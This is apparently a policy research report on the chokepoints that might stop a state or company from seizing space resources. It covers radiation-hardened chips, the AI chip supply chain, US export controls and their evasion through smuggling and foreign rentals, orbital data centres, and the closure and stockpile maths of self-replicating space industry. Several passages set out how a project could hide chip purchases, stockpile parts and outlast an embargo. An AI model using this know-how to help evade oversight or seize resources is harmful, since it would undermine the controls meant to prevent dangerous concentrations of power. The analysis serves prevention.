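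The best argument for hardened chips is that machines far from Earth may have to run for a decade without repairs. Forethought assumes that about 9% of AI chips fail each year in data centres on Earth, where radiation is hardly a factor. At that rate, only 39% would still work after ten years. But spares are light, and if a robot carried ten such chips that failed independently, the chance of at least one lasting the decade would be over 99%. A design flaw or a severe storm could still disable all ten at once, so a careful builder might add one slow hardened chip to restart the others.

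Memory is the weakest part of the commercial chips, but it may improve. *The Flash Memory That Space Can't Destroy* (Thompson, 2026) describes a new type of flash memory that stores data in a ferroelectric material and withstands the equivalent of 100 million X-rays, or about 1,000 krad if those are chest X-rays.

### What withholding them would achieve

A seed of 1,000 machines, each with three radiation-hardened computer boards, would need 3,000 boards. At $200,000 and one kilogram each, they would cost $600 million and weigh three tonnes, or 2% of one Starship load. The boards keep for years in dry storage, so a project could buy its entire supply before anyone became suspicious.

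A purchase that large would at least stand out. It would be twenty times the number of RAD750s in use on spacecraft by 2010, and makers would have to expand to fill it. The bottleneck would be packaging and testing, since about 30 wafers would yield enough processors even if half were faulty, and a large chip factory starts that many in an hour. Governments could ask makers to report unusual orders to get earlier notice of a seed. Buyers who wanted to hide a project could spread their orders over several years or use commercial chips.

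A refusal to sell would disrupt a project most after it had built its machines around one hardened chip, because redesigning and retesting a flight computer might take a year or two. But a project that expected a refusal would design for several kinds of chip from the start, and SpaceX already has years of experience with commercial ones.

The United States is again the main holder of this chokepoint, but China and Russia can supply themselves, so American export controls would mostly constrain countries without a hardened chip industry or a private group without government help. Foreign suppliers have a little leverage over SpaceX, because STMicroelectronics is European and TSMC makes AMD's 7 nm Versal in Taiwan. Both parts are probably replaceable, and SpaceX could store a year's supply of the microcontrollers in very little space.

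Switching to commercial AI chips would make an American project more dependent on foreign suppliers. BAE can have the RAD750 made in the United States, while the most advanced AI chips mostly depend on TSMC and ASML.

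## AI compute

A seizure of space resources would depend on AI compute, because AI would have to supply most of the labour for an industry among the asteroids. Keeping people alive in space is expensive, and the International Space Station normally houses only seven. Operators on Earth could control machines on the Moon remotely, since a signal takes only about 2.6 seconds to go there and back. For an asteroid 30 million km away, the round trip takes 200 seconds, and a robot that waited that long after every movement would get little done.

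### Where the compute would go

Design would probably use the most AI compute. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and factories that copy themselves would be harder to develop than a Moon lander. A country with AI systems that can do engineers' work could assemble a workforce of that size in its data centres, without a noticeable hiring campaign. AI could also train robots in simulated mines and, during missions, schedule flights and work out what to do when something breaks.

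Much less compute would have to travel with the seed. In Forethought's model of data centres in space, solar panels that supply one kilowatt continuously weigh about 17.6 kg, and radiators to get rid of the heat weigh another 5.7 kg. A thousand robots with a one-kilowatt AI chip each would need about 23 tonnes of panels and radiators, less than a sixth of one Starship load. As in the earlier example, chip controls could not stop someone from acquiring only a thousand chips.

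Withholding compute would mostly hit the design work, which happens on Earth before the first launch. This work looks like any other use of a data centre. Satellite images show the building and its cooling plant, but not whether the chips inside are designing asteroid furnaces or handling customer service. A supplier could hardly refuse compute to a space project alone, so it would have to stop selling to the whole company or country. That would cost it far more and be harder to justify before there is proof.

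### The supply chain

Most leading designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, are American, but production is mostly abroad. Printing the finest circuits requires ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each machine costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy. The machines print onto photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that comes mainly from Japan. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) puts the Japanese share above 90%. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

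A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make HBM. TSMC joins the memory and processor in one package using a process called CoWoS.

The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how soon a buyer would feel a refusal.

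| Step | Main suppliers | Where | When a refusal would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Over a year for new machines, sooner for spare parts |
| Photoresist and wafers | Several Japanese firms | Japan | Months, because photoresist goes off |
| Leading-edge processors | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | Months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Weeks to months |
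| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Weeks to months |

Supply is tightest in memory and packaging. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while the processor's share stayed near 13–14%. All three memory makers have effectively sold out. Epoch AI says some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines.

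The four big American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs and other products. If Taiwan halved its output of these wafers, AI companies could still get all they needed by outbidding phone makers. Halving the output of high-bandwidth memory, however, would roughly halve the production of AI chips, because they use nearly all of it. A government that wanted to slow AI for everyone would therefore do better to ration this memory than wafers. To stop one customer, it could restrict sales at any step in the supply chain, as long as nobody resold the goods to that customer.

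### Who could use it against whom

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have almost no leverage over heavy launch, but each could hold up AI chip production for nearly everybody, including American companies. AI chip production is the best chokepoint available to countries other than the United States and China.

However, countries that cut off chips or chipmaking machines to the United States would face retaliation. American firms supply much of the software that engineers use to design chips, and ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Washington also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. The United States could also replace some of the lost supply, because TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona and Intel has its own EUV machines. Those machines would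 keep working for a while without ASML, but they need its spare parts and engineers.

Japan, one of the four, has used its position before. In 2019 it put pressure on South Korea in a political dispute over a court case by tightening controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials. Korean factories kept running on their stocks and on the shipments that Japan still licensed, and Korean companies began to develop substitutes. Japan might go further to prevent a seizure of space resources than it did in that dispute, but no country has yet used its place in this supply chain against the United States.

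A refusal would also leave a developer with all the chips it already had. If 9% of them failed each year, three-quarters would still work three years after the cut-off. A developer that had planned to keep doubling its stock every year would have expected eight times its original stock by then, so it would have about 9% of the planned amount. That shortfall would be crippling if the project still needed better AI, but three-quarters of a very large stock would be enough if its existing AI could already design a seed.

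### What export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added controls on chip-making machines in 2023. These controls are the most extensive test so far of withholding compute from a capable rival.

By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, and the lag could grow to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Four years of export controls have therefore not kept China out of advanced AI. Chinese companies have found several ways to get compute or to manage with less.

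Smuggling is the crudest way around US chip export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Renting Nvidia chips in another country was easier for Chinese companies, and often legal. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre.

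China also makes its own AI chips. Its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines, and MacroPolo describes it as limited to 7 nm processes, well behind TSMC. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, stockpiled processors made by TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them through intermediaries before TSMC cut off the supply in 2024.

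Lithography has been much harder to replace. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government withheld the licence in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the substitution time for an EUV machine is about eleven years, longer than for any other input discussed so far.

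### Closing the rental route

On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect that restricts remote access to American AI chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, gives the purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The main terms, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets them out, are:

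- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equal to some 760 of them.
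- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences to receive advanced AI chips at all, unless the user has an American parent.

The effects are already visible. Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times, it expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas compute. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour between the end of October and late November, while Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

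Another cause of Z.AI's delay is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese developers have relied heavily on this method. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the chip rule and the limits on distillation as combined pressure on these developers. An AI developer that can refuse access to its model holds a small chokepoint, at least until someone else offers an equally good model.

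### How far the record carries over

The controls' share of the gap is hard to tell because Chinese developers were already behind in 2022, and nobody knows how quickly they would have caught up if they could have bought unlimited Nvidia chips. Moonshot's estimate is more specific, but it is a forecast about a complete cut-off that hasn't happened.

The United States restricted chip sales in October 2022 but did not restrict rentals until more than four years later, although renting was never a secret. In the timing condition for a cut-off, *notice* was short and *agree* was long, even with only one government deciding. Its policy also changed during that time. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in December 2025 it said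 Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A project that needed foreign supplies for three or four years might have finished before a coalition this slow agreed to cut them off.

A delay of several months can still matter in space. Suppose a nine-month lag in AI led to a nine-month lag in launching a seed, and that industry in space doubles every year. The leader's industry would then stay 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as large as its rival's, which gives it 63% of the total. That is roughly the split between Davidson's 60% country and everyone else. Because the controls in this example slow only the follower, they would help to prevent a Chinese seizure but make an American one a little easier.

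The chip controls also had less to achieve than controls on a seizure would. They benefited the United States whenever they kept China a little behind, whereas a seizure would need only one seed that was good enough. The Dutch and Japanese governments also restricted sales to China at Washington's request, which is almost no evidence of whether they would restrict sales to an American company over Washington's objections.

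### Better software, old chips and copied models

The amount of compute needed for a given task keeps falling. In late November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If the design work for a seed takes 10,000 H100 chips today, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, then in two years and five months it would fit on 760 chips, which a Chinese company could rent without triggering the new rule. A limit on compute becomes less effective every year unless governments keep lowering it, and a lower limit affects more ordinary users.

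Exporters cannot recall chips that they have already sold, so the November rule relies on the threat of restricting future sales. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This should work on a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not on a project that already has all the chips it needs.

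A trained model is even harder to control. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection could copy in 40 minutes. Running it would take about a dozen Nvidia B300 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. So a company without the compute to train a frontier model could run a stolen or freely published one on part of a single rack, though running a large workforce of AI engineers would take many racks.

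Under American law, the AI Diffusion Rule briefly meant that exporting the parameters of some advanced models could require a licence, but the November rule removed that control. Compute is therefore a better chokepoint before someone trains a sufficiently capable model than afterwards.

### Data centres in orbit

So far, all of this compute has been on the ground, but several companies now want to put a lot of it in space, in *orbital data centres*. Small ones already exist. The American start-up Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 in 2025, and China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites that have run one of Alibaba's models.

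SpaceX's plan is much larger, at up to a million satellites. Its application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, described them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that harnesses all the power of its star, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth by 2035 and all by 2040, as Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

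Orbit is attractive for AI compute because a solar panel there can get nearly constant sun. A panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth, and it needs hardly any batteries. Forethought compared the five-year cost of a gigawatt of AI compute on Earth and in orbit. The comparison assumes $25.6 billion of servers in every case, so the last column shows the cost of everything else.

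| Where and how | Total cost | Cost without servers |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, on the grid | $37.6bn | $12.0bn |
| Earth, own solar panels and gas | $36.8bn | $11.2bn |
| Earth, own solar panels and batteries | $42.5bn | $16.9bn |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2bn | $22.6bn |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0bn | $9.4bn |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3bn | $4.7bn |

Computing in orbit would cost the same as on the ground at a launch cost near $100 per kg, which Forethought estimates would require every Starship booster and ship to fly about ten times. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment than data centres use on Earth. Even the cheapest orbital case costs only 18% less than the best option on the ground, because the servers cost the same in both places.

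Forethought doesn't expect orbital data centres to provide a meaningful share of AI compute before 2030, barring transformative AI. In its slower scenario, 1,095 Starship flights in 2031 carry about 4 gigawatts of data centres into orbit, whereas companies may build 100 gigawatts on Earth by 2030. In its faster scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought thinks much, and perhaps most, of the new compute in the 2030s could plausibly go to space.

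Others are more doubtful. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, reviewed four cost models that put orbital compute at between one and a half and more than three times the cost on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the licence. SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts a year, which it says will take thousands of flights. At the ratio in Forethought's slower scenario, it would take about 27,000 flights a year.

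Cooling looks like an expense that could delay the crossover rather than a physical barrier. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos 2026), published by Brookings, raises doubts about cooling and cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators. By Forethought's figures, panels of this size at 20°C would radiate 126 megawatts of heat. They would weigh about 720 tonnes and cost $72 million to launch at $100 per kg, compared with $3.2 billion for the servers they cool. Nobody has flown radiators this light at such a scale. With the International Space Station's much heavier design, they would weigh nearly 10,000 tonnes and cost almost $1 billion to launch.

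Repairs and communication are bigger problems. Nobody can replace a dead chip in orbit, so at a failure rate of 9% a year, 38% of the compute would be gone after five years. Training a frontier model also requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and today's laser links between satellites are far too slow for this, carrying 1 to 100 gigabits a second over long distances. A finished model can answer separate questions without such links, so orbital data centres would probably run finished models at first, while training stayed on Earth. *AI Infrastructure in Space* proposes putting AI in orbit only where the location has some advantage, such as being close to the data.

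### Inspecting and governing compute in orbit

A country can send police or inspectors into a data centre on its own territory. Malaysia, for example, could close one in Johor no matter who owned the chips. If the same chips were on a satellite, no host country would have that power.

Orbital data centers are still subject to law. The International Bar Association's *In orbit* explains that jurisdiction begins with the state that registers the satellite, under the same treaty article that would apply to a propellant depot. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes extending this to the data on board, by analogy with ships, which follow the law of the country where their owner registered them. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) calls the current arrangement a "Jurisdictional Mirage" because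 one country may control the hardware while others have claims on the data.

Preventing a seizure depends less on whose data is being processed than on who can order the operator to switch off the chips. Only the American government can give that order for an American satellite, and it has few rules ready for the purpose. US licensing covers launches, radio frequencies and the observation of Earth, but there are no specific rules for AI data centres in orbit, according to Project DisCo, a technology-industry blog. In March 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres in the United States. An article in The Space Review contrasts this bill with the companies' plans for orbit, which is not American territory. Congress could still pass a law covering satellites on the American registry, which foreign rivals could not do.

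American export rules have a related gap. The remote-access rule applies to exports and transfers, but launching something into space does not count as an export. It is therefore unclear whether the rule would apply to an American company that launched its own chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. The government could close this gap quickly.

Inspectors couldn't visit the chips after launch, and a program can move from one satellite to another in seconds. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) notes that existing rules assume fixed servers on the ground. It suggests building legal limits into the software that assigns the work and keeping logs that reveal tampering. Both measures require the operator's cooperation.

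On the other hand, a satellite can't be hidden underground like a data centre. Outsiders could also estimate how much computing power a satellite can support by measuring its solar panels. Forethought's figures for a large Starlink satellite imply about 50 kilowatts from 257 square metres of panels. An inspector who counted the chips at the launch pad would know the maximum for the rest of the satellite's life, because adding more would take another launch, whereas a data centre on Earth can add chips soon after an inspection.

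Outsiders would find it hard to shut down an orbital data centre without force. Missile attacks would at best be a poor blockade, since Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a satellite only a few million. Refusing to supply the chips is cheaper and less dangerous.

It may also be the only option, because SpaceX owns both the rocket and xAI, a frontier AI developer. Tokos warns that other AI companies could come to depend on SpaceX. Anthropic has already partnered with it, and Google, which has its own plans for orbital data centres, has been in talks. But Forethought expects chip production to limit the growth of orbital compute more than launches do once Starship flies regularly. If launch cost $100 per kg, servers would make up 73% of the cost of an orbital data centre, and their most advanced parts would still come mainly from Taiwan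 and South Korea.

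## How long space industry would depend on Earth

An orbital data centre would need new chips from Earth every few years. If a space industry made its own chips and everything else it needed, no supplier on Earth could slow it down. Engineers measure this self-sufficiency by *closure*, the share by mass of new and replacement equipment that an industry makes from local materials. At 95% closure, every tonne of new equipment still contains 50 kg from Earth.

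### What a factory needs to copy itself

A chapter in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes how a factory on the Moon might build copies of itself. It distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information, meaning that the factory has to make all its own parts from local material, power the work, and control it. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes that operators on Earth control such a factory on the Moon, but then cutting the radio link would stop it.

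Energy looks like the easiest of these. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that a settlement of 1,000 people would need about 1,800 tonnes of new equipment a year, and that making it locally would add 7.7 megawatts to the settlement's power demand. That is about 38 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. At this rate, a 10,000-tonne industry that doubled its mass in a year would need about 50 megawatts, which under 900 tonnes of solar panels could supply in constant sunlight.

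Closure is harder to achieve for matter. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, calls near-complete closure the most critical issue, because the factory has to make every tool as well as every part. Each tool has its own parts, which may need further tools. If each kind of part adds an average of *r* new kinds to the list of what the factory must make, a list of *N* kinds grows to *N*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 0.9, a list of 1,000 grows to 10,000, and when *r* is 1, the list never ends. Earth's economy proves that a complete list exists, but the NASA team didn't know how short one could be.

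Some elements are also scarce on the Moon. The team calculated how much soil a factory would have to process to get enough of each:

kg of soil per kg of machine = share of the element in the machine / (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

Copper makes up about 14 parts per million of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. If a machine is 1% copper and the plant recovers 93% of the metal in the soil it digs, the copper for each kilogram of machine takes about 750 kg of soil. The same amount of aluminium takes only 0.16 kg of soil, so a sensible designer would use aluminium wire.

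A factory built from 84 elements, in the proportions American industry uses, would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram to make everything locally. A design restricted to 18 elements would need 45 kg. All the designs reached 90% closure with 2–14 kg. The last tenth therefore requires ten to a thousand times as much digging, and the team suggested it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest as "vitamin parts".

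### What the engineering studies estimate

The NASA team's seed factory weighs 100 tonnes. It takes a year to unpack on the Moon and then builds 100 tonnes of machinery per working year. If every new factory builds at the same rate, there will be 512 factories after ten working years, weighing 51,200 tonnes in total. The team allowed 20 calendar years for this, presumably because solar-powered machines stand idle during the two-week lunar night. If the factories cooperated on each copy, their number would grow about 2.7-fold per working year instead of doubling.

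The well-known figure of 100 tonnes is a rough estimate. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the study, explain that they chose it partly because it was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. The smallest practical plant for leaching metals out of soil weighs about a tonne, which also set a lower limit. They chose the one-year copying time similarly and called their masses "only crude estimates". Metzger's *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) points out that an earlier cost estimate assumed only 80% closure. A fully closed factory would need more kinds of machine and so would weigh more.

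*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) avoids that problem by starting with a factory that cannot copy itself. The NASA engineers first published this model in 2013. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth. These machines build a second generation that is 2.5 times as heavy because it is made of poor alloys. Later generations improve until the sixth makes everything locally. The process could take about 20 years and 12 tonnes of deliveries, and would leave 156 tonnes of industry. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes of deliveries, it could leave as much as 40,000 tonnes.

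Printing speed largely determines how fast the industry can grow. Eight printers that each produce half a kilogram an hour and run 70% of the time make 24.5 tonnes a year. Commercial printers produced only 0.10–0.15 kg an hour when Metzger and colleagues wrote, and at 0.1 kg an hour the yearly output falls to 4.9 tonnes. One generation might then take ten years to build the next. They propose printing moulds and casting most parts in metal. They also warn that the first nation to control such an industry would have "a perpetual lead in industrial power".

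*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a much smaller design, a probe under 100 kg that collects asteroid material with a robotic arm and prints about 70% of each copy's mass. It carries the chips, solar cells and optics for its copies from Earth, so it can make only as many copies as it has sets of parts. On launch costs alone, it becomes cheaper than sending ordinary probes after about 17 copies.

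| Study | Mass sent at first | Closure | Timescale | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 100 t | 90–95% at first, 100% possible later | One copy per working year | Fully automatic mining and assembly |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 t, rising to 12–41 t with later deliveries | Rises to 100% | About 20 years | Robots become steadily more independent |
| Borgue and Hein | Under 100 kg, plus stored parts | About 70% | Launch possible by about 2030 | Earth supplies all electronics |
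| Turyshev | A plant making 100 t a year | Cuts ten years of deliveries from 1,000 t to 419 t | Three years to reach full output | Some imports continue |

### The parts that come last

Electronics are a small share of the mass and the hardest part to replace. In Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines, electronics account for about 390 kg of the 7.7 tonnes, or 5%. A lunar industry that made everything except electronics would therefore have about 95% closure by mass. In their plan, the industry makes resistors and capacitors first, then circuit boards, and chips only in the fifth generation.

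Chips come so late because the equipment to make them is enormous compared with the product. One of ASML's EUV machines weighs around 180 tonnes, nearly twice as much as NASA's whole seed, and a chip factory has hundreds of other machines. Even the printers that can make solar cells and simple electronics weigh over 100 kg, more than Borgue and Hein's entire probe. The NASA team also expected ball bearings and precision instruments to come late, because shipping a few kilograms from Earth avoids the need to build a specialised workshop.

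A space industry would not need the best chips for everything. The processor in the Perseverance rover is decades behind the latest ones, and Metzger and colleagues think crude lunar chips would be adequate for most machines. Robots that had to operate autonomously on a distant asteroid would be harder to supply, because they would need advanced AI chips, which are made with EUV machines.

Scarce elements are probably a smaller obstacle. Ice at the lunar poles contains carbon and nitrogen. Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that lunar and asteroid materials together would be enough for full closure, and thinks a factory could even build simple nuclear reactors from lunar resources.

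### How imports limit growth

Let *M* be the mass of an industry in space, *g* the rate at which it grows, *d* the share of its equipment that wears out each year, and *c* its closure. In a year it has to build *gM* of equipment to grow and *dM* to replace what wore out. A fraction 1 − *c* of all this comes from Earth, so

yearly imports = (1 − *c*)(*g* + *d*)*M*

Now suppose that imports cannot exceed *L* tonnes a year, because rockets are scarce or other governments limit them. Solving for the growth rate gives

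*g* = *L* / ((1 − *c*)*M*) − *d*

As the industry gets bigger, its growth slows, and it stops when replacing worn equipment uses up all the imports:

largest possible *M* = *L* / ((1 − *c*)*d*)

If the industry imports 1,000 tonnes a year and 10% of its mass wears out annually, it levels off at 200,000 tonnes with 95% closure and at 10 million tonnes with 99.9% closure.

Turyshev uses the same kind of balance for a settlement's equipment. With 3,000 tonnes of new equipment a year, wear lengthens the time to build the settlement from 9 years to about 13, and with 1,000 tonnes a year the builders never finish. Those figures imply that about 6% of the equipment wears out each year. Machines digging abrasive lunar dust without human mechanics might wear out faster, so 10% a year seems a reasonable guess for them.

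These ceilings are far below the scale of a Dyson swarm. If all 10 million tonnes were solar panels at 17.6 kg per kilowatt, they would produce about 570 gigawatts, less than 3% of the power humanity uses now. Even if the panels produced a thousand times more power per kilogram, their output would be hundreds of millions of times smaller than that of a thousandth of a swarm. An industry that needs even a thousandth of its mass from Earth therefore could not take most of the Sun's output by building more of itself. The ceiling is looser for simple products such as foil mirrors, which might contain no imported parts. It would then apply only to the factories making them.

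### What happens when the supplies stop

Suppose other countries cut off supplies to a space industry that has 10,000 tonnes of equipment, 99% closure and a stockpile of 100 tonnes of imported parts. Each tonne of new equipment needs 10 kg of those parts, so the stockpile is enough to build 10,000 tonnes. If the industry builds only the 1,000 tonnes a year it needs to maintain itself, the stockpile lasts ten years.

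An industry that doubles every year runs out much sooner. Continuous growth at that pace means *g* = ln 2, or about 0.69. After *t* years it has used

(1 − *c*)(*g* + *d*)*M*(e^(*gt*) − 1) / *g*

tonnes of parts, where *M* is the mass at the start. Setting this to 100 gives a *t* of 0.91 years, or about eleven months. The table applies both calculations to other levels of closure. The second column uses the 5% share of electronics from Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines.

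| Closure | Electronics that still come from Earth | Largest mass with 1,000 t of imports a year | Store lasts with no growth | Store lasts if the industry doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | All | 200,000 t | 2 years | 3 months |
| 99% | A fifth | 1 million t | 10 years | 11 months |
| 99.9% | A fiftieth | 10 million t | 100 years | 3.3 years |
| 99.95% | A hundredth | 20 million t | 200 years | 4.2 years |

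An embargo may still prevent a seizure even if the industry keeps running for ten years, because the industry can last that long only by giving up the growth a seizure depends on. However, its owners might use the ten years to learn to make the missing parts. If they saw an embargo coming, they would probably stop expanding at once and use their machines to build a chip factory.

Closure by mass also makes the industry look sturdier than it is. Turyshev notes that extra structural material can't replace a missing sensor or catalyst. Similarly, a store with plenty of processors will still fail when its bearings run out. Robots could make the store last longer, though, by salvaging parts from broken machines. Once both the store and the salvage were used up, wear of 10% a year would halve the industry in about seven years.

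### How few launches a seed needs

Metzger and colleagues put the mass needed in low Earth orbit at about four kilograms for each kilogram landed near the lunar poles. Most of that mass is propellant and the lander. NASA's 100-tonne seed therefore needs 400 tonnes in low Earth orbit. Launching that much would take three Starship flights at 150 tonnes each, or 16 flights of China's existing Long March 5, which lifts about 25 tonnes.

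The ratio applies to purpose-built landers. A Starship that lands the cargo itself needs more propellant because it also has to carry its own heavy structure. The last column uses the earlier example of ten tanker flights per cargo ship. The bottom row covers the case where NASA's team underestimated the mass tenfold.

| Seed | Landed mass | Mass in low orbit | Long March 5 flights | Starship flights, with separate landers | Starship flights, landing the ships themselves |
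|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger and colleagues, slow case | 12 t | 48 t | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Metzger and colleagues, fast case | 41 t | 164 t | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| NASA | 100 t | 400 t | 16 | 3 | 11 |
| Ten times NASA's mass | 1,000 t | 4,000 t | 160 | 27 | 77 |

These numbers are minimums. Metzger and colleagues spread their deliveries over several generations, and six separate Starship deliveries would take 66 flights rather than 11. If each ship needed 20 tankers, NASA's seed would take 21 flights. Even so, every number in the last column is well below the 145 Starship flights a year that American regulators have approved. A rival with a few dozen heavy flights a year could also send a seed, even if the United States had 99% of the world's launch capacity.

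The seed may weigh less than the supplies it later needs from Earth. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year for ten years would reach about 100,000 tonnes. At 95% closure, it would import nearly 5,900 tonnes over that time, half of it in the final year. Delivering those imports would take about 430 Starship flights, with ten tankers per cargo ship. At 99% closure, it would need about 1,200 tonnes and 88 flights. At 99.9%, it would need under 120 tonnes, which one cargo ship could carry.

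A launch limit is therefore a poor way to stop a seed, though it would work better at keeping a half-closed industry from growing. To stop a seed, it would have to be close to a total ban, because a dozen flights look like an ordinary month for a busy rocket company.

### The order in which the chokepoints would fail

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes independence from Earth as a series of stages, in which an industry first imports precision components, tools and spare parts, then makes more and more of them itself. The chokepoints would also become less effective in stages. The table below shows the likely order, though some neighbouring rows could change places.

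| Chokepoint | It stops working when |
|---|---|
| Radiation-hardened chips | The project has stored enough, or has tested ordinary chips. This probably happens before the first launch. |
| AI compute for design work | The designs and the trained AI models exist. |
| Propellant from Earth for journeys beyond low orbit | Plants on the Moon make enough of it. |
| Heavy launch | The remaining imports fit on ordinary rockets. |
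| Operators and radio links on Earth | The machines can run and repair themselves without supervision. |
| Advanced chips, and any rocket that can deliver them | The industry has its own chip factory. |

Heavy launch stops being an effective chokepoint somewhere between 99% and 99.9% closure. At 99% closure, a 10,000-tonne industry that doubles every year would start out importing about 80 tonnes a year, which requires launching 320 tonnes to low orbit. At 99.9%, it would import 8 tonnes, which requires launching 32 tonnes to low orbit, and two Long March 5 flights could do that. Many more countries and companies could then supply the industry, and a coalition trying to isolate it would have to include all of them.

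The pads and licences that control ordinary launches remain a chokepoint for longer, because any import has to be launched from somewhere, but they don't help if the government in charge of the pad supports the project. The remaining chokepoint is the supply of chips, which lasts the longest. It is somewhat reassuring that this is also the one that countries other than the United States and China control.

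Unfortunately, chips are also the easiest of these inputs to stockpile. At 99.95% closure, the ten years of doubling in the earlier example would use about 59 tonnes of them. If chips cost $30,000 a kilogram, that would be about $1.8 billion, less than 2% of what SpaceX plans to spend on its Louisiana spaceport. But the stockpile wouldn't last much longer than those ten years, because each further doubling would need as many chips as all the earlier growth combined. A project could therefore become large using stored chips, but it would have to make its own to become large enough for a seizure.

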